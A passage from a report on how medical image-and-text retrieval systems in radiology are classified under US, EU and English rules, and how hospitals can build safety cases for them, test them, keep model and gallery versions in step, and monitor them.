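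The last two columns apply general rules to a case that the regulators' guidance doesn't discuss by name. They also depend on the software's stated purpose, but staff can use it for something else. For example, a doctor could look up a patient's X-ray in the teaching search, which nobody would have tested for that use. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the research search off the workstations where radiologists write reports.

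### Image and text queries in US law

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that advises health professionals is not a medical device. The guidance from the FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, isn't binding, but its four criteria come from a statute, and software has to meet all of them:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or signals such as an ECG trace.
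2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not rely mainly on the software.

A diagnostic search that starts from an X-ray fails the first criterion, even if it returns only old reports, because the image encoder has to process the X-ray. FDA's closest example is software that ranks possible diagnoses by how an abnormality looks in an image, which FDA treats as a device. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also reads the guidance as keeping such image analysis under FDA oversight. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expects the updated guidance to have little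 effect on traditional radiology AI.

Searching old reports with a typed query is harder to classify. The search meets the first criterion because the text encoder doesn't process images. FDA counts a radiology report as medical information about a patient, but it means information related to that patient's care. A report about someone else would have to qualify as "other medical information", which FDA describes as independently verified and validated. Guidelines and published studies fit that description, but a routine report that one radiologist wrote and nobody checked probably doesn't.

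The fourth criterion is also difficult to meet. One of FDA's examples, a tool that searches a database of clinical studies and suggests cancer drugs, passes because the doctor receives the full study reports and can see which studies best match the patient. A similar tool for depression fails because it provides neither. By analogy, a retrieval system would have to show whole reports and explain why each one matched, which a cosine similarity can't do.

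Urgent uses also fail the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice. A text search tool used to help decide whether a collapsing patient has a tension pneumothorax would therefore be a medical device.

Even when a user searches X-rays by typing a query and uploads no image, the image encoder has already processed every X-ray in the gallery. The search therefore seems to fail the first criterion if it has a diagnostic purpose.

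Retrieval-augmented drafting software is unlikely to be exempt from FDA device rules. FDA doesn't intend to enforce these rules against software that summarises a radiologist's own findings and proposes a diagnosis from clinical guidelines, if the radiologist reviews the result. This policy excludes software that analyses the image itself or bases its diagnosis on information that can't be traced to "well-understood and accepted sources". Software that drafts reports from X-rays therefore doesn't qualify, and software that uses only typed findings and other patients' reports probably doesn't either, because those reports are unlikely to count as accepted sources.

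### European device law and the AI Act

The European Commission's *Decision steps to assist qualification of Medical Device Software (MDSW)* include two questions that matter for retrieval: whether the software does more with data than store, archive, communicate or perform a "simple search", and whether it acts for the benefit of individual patients. For a tool that builds research cohorts, the answer to the second question would normally be no, so device law wouldn't cover it.

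The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) defines simple search as matching a record's metadata to search criteria, or retrieving information as a library does. Listing every chest X-ray from March is one example. The definition excludes searches that use natural language processing and contribute to a medical purpose. Under the guidance, software may also be a medical device if it searches medical images for findings that support a diagnosis. Medical CLIP retrieval does this when a doctor uses it for a second opinion.

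Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation then sets the risk class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The Medical Device Coordination Group combines the patient's condition with the role of the information:

| Patient's condition | Informs care | Drives care | Diagnoses or treats |
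|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

For a patient with a suspected tension pneumothorax, software that shows old cases for reference could be in class IIa, while software that drafts the diagnosis could be in class III. The class therefore depends largely on how the manufacturer describes the software's purpose. If a supplier argues that a draft only informs the radiologist, the hospital should judge that claim against how its staff will use the draft.

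The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, data governance, logging and human oversight for "high-risk" AI. Medical AI is generally high-risk if a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, must review it. This review is required for devices in class IIa and above. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI under product laws, including device law. The later date applies to most diagnostic retrieval, though device law itself is already in force.

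A system already on the market by then is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing an encoder could count as a significant change, because it alters every embedding that the search uses. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Manufacturers may not need separate assessments under device law and the AI Act, because one integrated procedure covers both, according to Team-NB, an association of notified bodies. This may still change. A December 2025 Commission proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of that proposal.

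### England's clinical risk standards

England has two further standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use the systems. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers run a risk management process in proportion to the danger, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Hospitals need their own process for assessing and managing risks when they install and use the system. A hospital that builds a search tool from publicly available model weights would in effect have to meet both standards.

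Official pages differ on how binding NHS clinical risk management standards are. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required". The review says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which is a weaker duty. Parliament has since created a duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use those powers in future revisions of the standards.

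The current versions of NHS England's two clinical risk management standards date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they don't adequately address AI. Neither includes instructions for testing an encoder or maintaining a gallery. Eleven focus groups in 2025 named AI governance as a gap and asked for stronger monitoring after installation. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for the consultation on new versions.

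### A safety case for retrieval

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It draws on a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to record how each hazard is detected, evaluated, mitigated and monitored, with a date or version number for every change.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, helps developers write the part of a safety argument that concerns a trained model. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers state a claim and attach the evidence for it. For example, if a safety requirement limits how often a search may return images or reports with an excluded finding, developers have to show at the data stage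 that the test images include small and partly treated examples of that finding, and at the verification stage that the model stayed within the limit.

The safety argument for a retrieval system also needs to cover the archive it searches, because the archive can change every day without any training. A claim that the model is safe does not cover false reports newly added to the archive.

The following invented entry shows how a hazard log could treat one retrieval error:

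| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Use | A doctor is unsure whether a patient's X-ray shows a pneumothorax and types "no pneumothorax" to find normal X-rays for comparison |
| Hazard | The results include X-rays that show a pneumothorax |
| Causes | The encoder gives too little weight to "no", the original radiologist missed the finding, or the gallery holds an uncorrected report |
| Effect | The doctor takes the patient's pneumothorax for a normal appearance, and treatment comes late |
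| Controls | A filter that keeps only reports that deny a pneumothorax, the relevant sentence beside each image, and a ban on urgent use |
| Test | Two radiologists check the returned images, not just the reports |
| Remaining risk | Pneumothoraces that the original radiologist missed |

The filter is the main safeguard, since training alone doesn't make negated searches such as "no pneumothorax" reliable. If 3% of the images returned by such searches show a pneumothorax and the filter removes 95% of these, about 0.15% of the remaining images still show one. With five images per search, about one search in 130 would include at least one image showing a pneumothorax. In a hospital that runs 10,000 such searches a year, that would be roughly 75 searches.

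The 95% figure is plausible only for errors in reading the reports. If the original radiologist missed a small pneumothorax and wrote "no pneumothorax", the filter keeps the image. The second control then makes the problem worse, because the doctor sees the incorrect "no pneumothorax" beside the image.

To have 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of results show a pneumothorax, the hospital would need 299 independent results with no pneumothorax, because 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 0.05. A system with a true rate of 0.15% would fail this test 36% of the time. Testing 473 results and allowing one pneumothorax gives the same confidence, and the same system would pass 84% of the time. The results should come from different patients and from several wordings of the query, because repeating one search 300 times would mostly test the same few images.

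For this use, a fixed set of X-rays is a safer control than any in the table. A radiologist could assemble the set from normal X-rays that later CT scans had confirmed, and the doctor could open it without searching.

### Testing before release

Regulators assess a manufacturer's evidence for a product, but the gallery, scanners and patients differ between hospitals. The 2024 statement by five radiology societies on AI tools therefore sets out what buyers should consider before using a tool clinically and how to monitor it afterwards. The statement covers radiology AI in general, so the details below about retrieval are this report's application of it.

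A random sample of a hospital's own recent X-rays shows how the system performs on ordinary work, but it contains few dangerous findings. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, 1,000 X-rays include about 20. If the search handles 18 of those correctly, the true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The hospital would have to add older cases with the finding and report them separately, so that they don't distort the overall rate. It also has to remove the test patients' other examinations from the collection being searched, or the search may succeed by retrieving another examination of the same patient.

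Before testing whether the model performs worse for some patient groups, the hospital should choose which groups to compare and decide what it will do if it finds a difference. If it compares 20 groups and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the comparisons are independent. These tests need data protected by privacy law, such as race. The European Union has widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, so that it covers organisations that use AI as well as those that supply it, but only where using the data is strictly necessary.

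In a silent trial, the system runs on new patients, but nobody who treats them sees the results. This exposes problems that tests on a curated archive can miss, such as missing views, mislabelled projections and searches that finish after the radiologist has signed the report. Staff can then compare each top result with the signed report and grade the differences by severity. They also need a rule for when the system seems to have found something the radiologist missed, because someone may need to call the patient.

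A reader study can test whether wrong results would mislead anyone, which a silent trial can't. Researchers deliberately include some retrieved reports that don't fit the patient. A single hospital might find this too expensive, but several hospitals with the same software could share a study.

The hospital should write down its pass marks before it sees any results, and should compare them with the upper end of the uncertainty range for the error rate. If 20 of 1,000 top results contain a serious error, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.1%, so the system would fail a limit of 3%. The hospital must also fix the threshold for abstention in advance, using different patients from those in the final test. Otherwise staff may choose a threshold that happens to suit the test patients.

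Reporting checklists help other hospitals judge studies of these models. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, covers items such as the data source and the reference standard. DECIDE-AI is for small, early studies of AI used in patient care. A retrieval paper should also describe the gallery: how many reports it holds, when and where radiologists wrote them, how many are normal, and whether it includes earlier examinations of the test patients. Without these details, another hospital can't tell whether the results would apply to its own archive.

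### Keeping the model and gallery in step

Search results can change after deployment when someone updates the model or adds items to the gallery. To trace an error, staff need to know which versions of the model and gallery were in use. A practical design stores a link to the original study with each gallery item, along with the date the item was added and the version of the encoder that embedded it. The system also records each search's query, results and scores. These logs contain patient information, so they need the same protection as the archive.

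The link to the original study matters most when a radiologist corrects a report. If a radiologist adds a note that an earlier report missed a nodule, the gallery still contains the statement that the lungs are clear until it is updated, and the search can return that statement for someone else. The link also matters when a hospital has to delete a patient's data, because it must delete the embedding and any backup copies as well as the report.

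A model update makes the stored embeddings unusable, because two encoders can represent the same relationships in different directions. Suppose the new model rotates every embedding of the old one by the same rotation *R*. Then

$$ (Rv)\cdot(Rt)=v\cdot t,\qquad\text{but in general}\qquad (Rv)\cdot t\neq v\cdot t $$

The new model ranks results exactly as the old one did if it has embedded both the X-ray and the reports. But if the gallery still holds the old report embeddings, the scores are meaningless. For example, if the X-ray embedding *v* and the report embedding *t* are both (1, 0), rotating *v* by 90 degrees moves it to (0, 1), and the score of a perfect match drops from 1 to 0. The search still returns five reports and shows no error message.

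A hospital that replaces its model can build the new index beside the old one, run a fixed set of test queries on both, and switch only when the new results pass. At 100 images a second, a collection the size of MIMIC-CXR takes about an hour to embed, so testing will usually take longer than embedding. Keeping the old model and index together lets staff switch back quickly if something goes wrong.

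Changing the software may also create legal work for the supplier. The Medical Device Coordination Group expects manufacturers to assess whether a change affects the software's status as a medical device or its risk class. Adding a drafting function to a research search tool would almost certainly affect one or the other.

### Monitoring, incidents and withdrawal

Some warning signs can be detected without a radiologist. A new scanner could lower the typical top similarity score or make the system abstain more often, and a poisoned or faulty item could become a new hub, meaning it is retrieved for many unrelated queries. But none of these signs measures clinical errors, so someone also has to review a sample of results by hand.

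A hospital that checks small samples of results is slow to detect changes in the error rate. Suppose the usual rate of serious errors is 2% and a radiologist checks 200 results a month. The expected number of errors is four, and a common rule raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the expected number, which here means ten errors. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the expected number is only eight, and the chance of an alarm in a given month is about 28%. The hospital would take three or four months on average to notice the increase. Checking 200 results a week would shorten this to three or four weeks, but would take four times as much of radiologists' time.

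Staff also need an easy way to report wrong results. If a gallery item contains a false statement, the hospital can use the logs to find every search that returned it and check the patients concerned. EU device law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the authorities, so hospitals need to tell manufacturers what they find. An error in a gallery can easily go uninvestigated because the supplier made the encoder and the hospital wrote the radiology reports, so the contract should say who investigates.

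A withdrawal plan lists who can switch the search off at any hour and which results require them to do so. Switching off a teaching tool causes little disruption. If the software is used to draft reports, though, the department may have planned its staffing around it, and managers will be reluctant to stop it unless radiologists can clear the worklist without it.

### Products and evidence

It isn't clear whether any authorised product uses a medical CLIP model to retrieve images or reports. Commercial image search software exists, but in the study by Böttcher and colleagues, the Siemens software compared only images. None of the medical CLIP retrieval papers discussed above reports an evaluation in live care. A hospital considering a product should ask the supplier whether the authorisation covers the search function itself. The Medical Device Coordination Group notes that one product can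 combine device and non-device modules, and it expects manufacturers to tell users which are which.

The evidence behind the individual steps is also thin:

| Step | Who asks for it | Evidence that it reduces retrieval errors |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation as a device | US and EU law, for diagnostic uses | No direct comparison |
| Hazard log and safety case | England's standards | NHS England credits the standards with reducing risk but gives no error rates |
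| Local testing and monitoring | Mainly radiology societies | They can reveal errors, but someone still has to act on them |
| Training for negation | Researchers | Better results on benchmarks, none in live care |
| Abstention | Researchers | Fewer errors among answered queries, mostly in exact-pair tests |
| Similar cases with confirmed diagnoses | Researchers | More correct diagnoses in some reader studies, all with image-only search |
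| Versioned gallery and full re-indexing | Researchers and engineering practice | No clinical study, but mixing embeddings from different models clearly breaks the search |

Simple safeguards, such as re-embedding a gallery or recording which model produced a result, do not need a randomised trial to justify them. Safeguards that take up radiologists' time or allow a hospital to relax other checks need stronger evidence. If a department lets radiologists read drafts less carefully because the system abstains on uncertain cases, it needs evidence from its own patients that the remaining drafts are safer.
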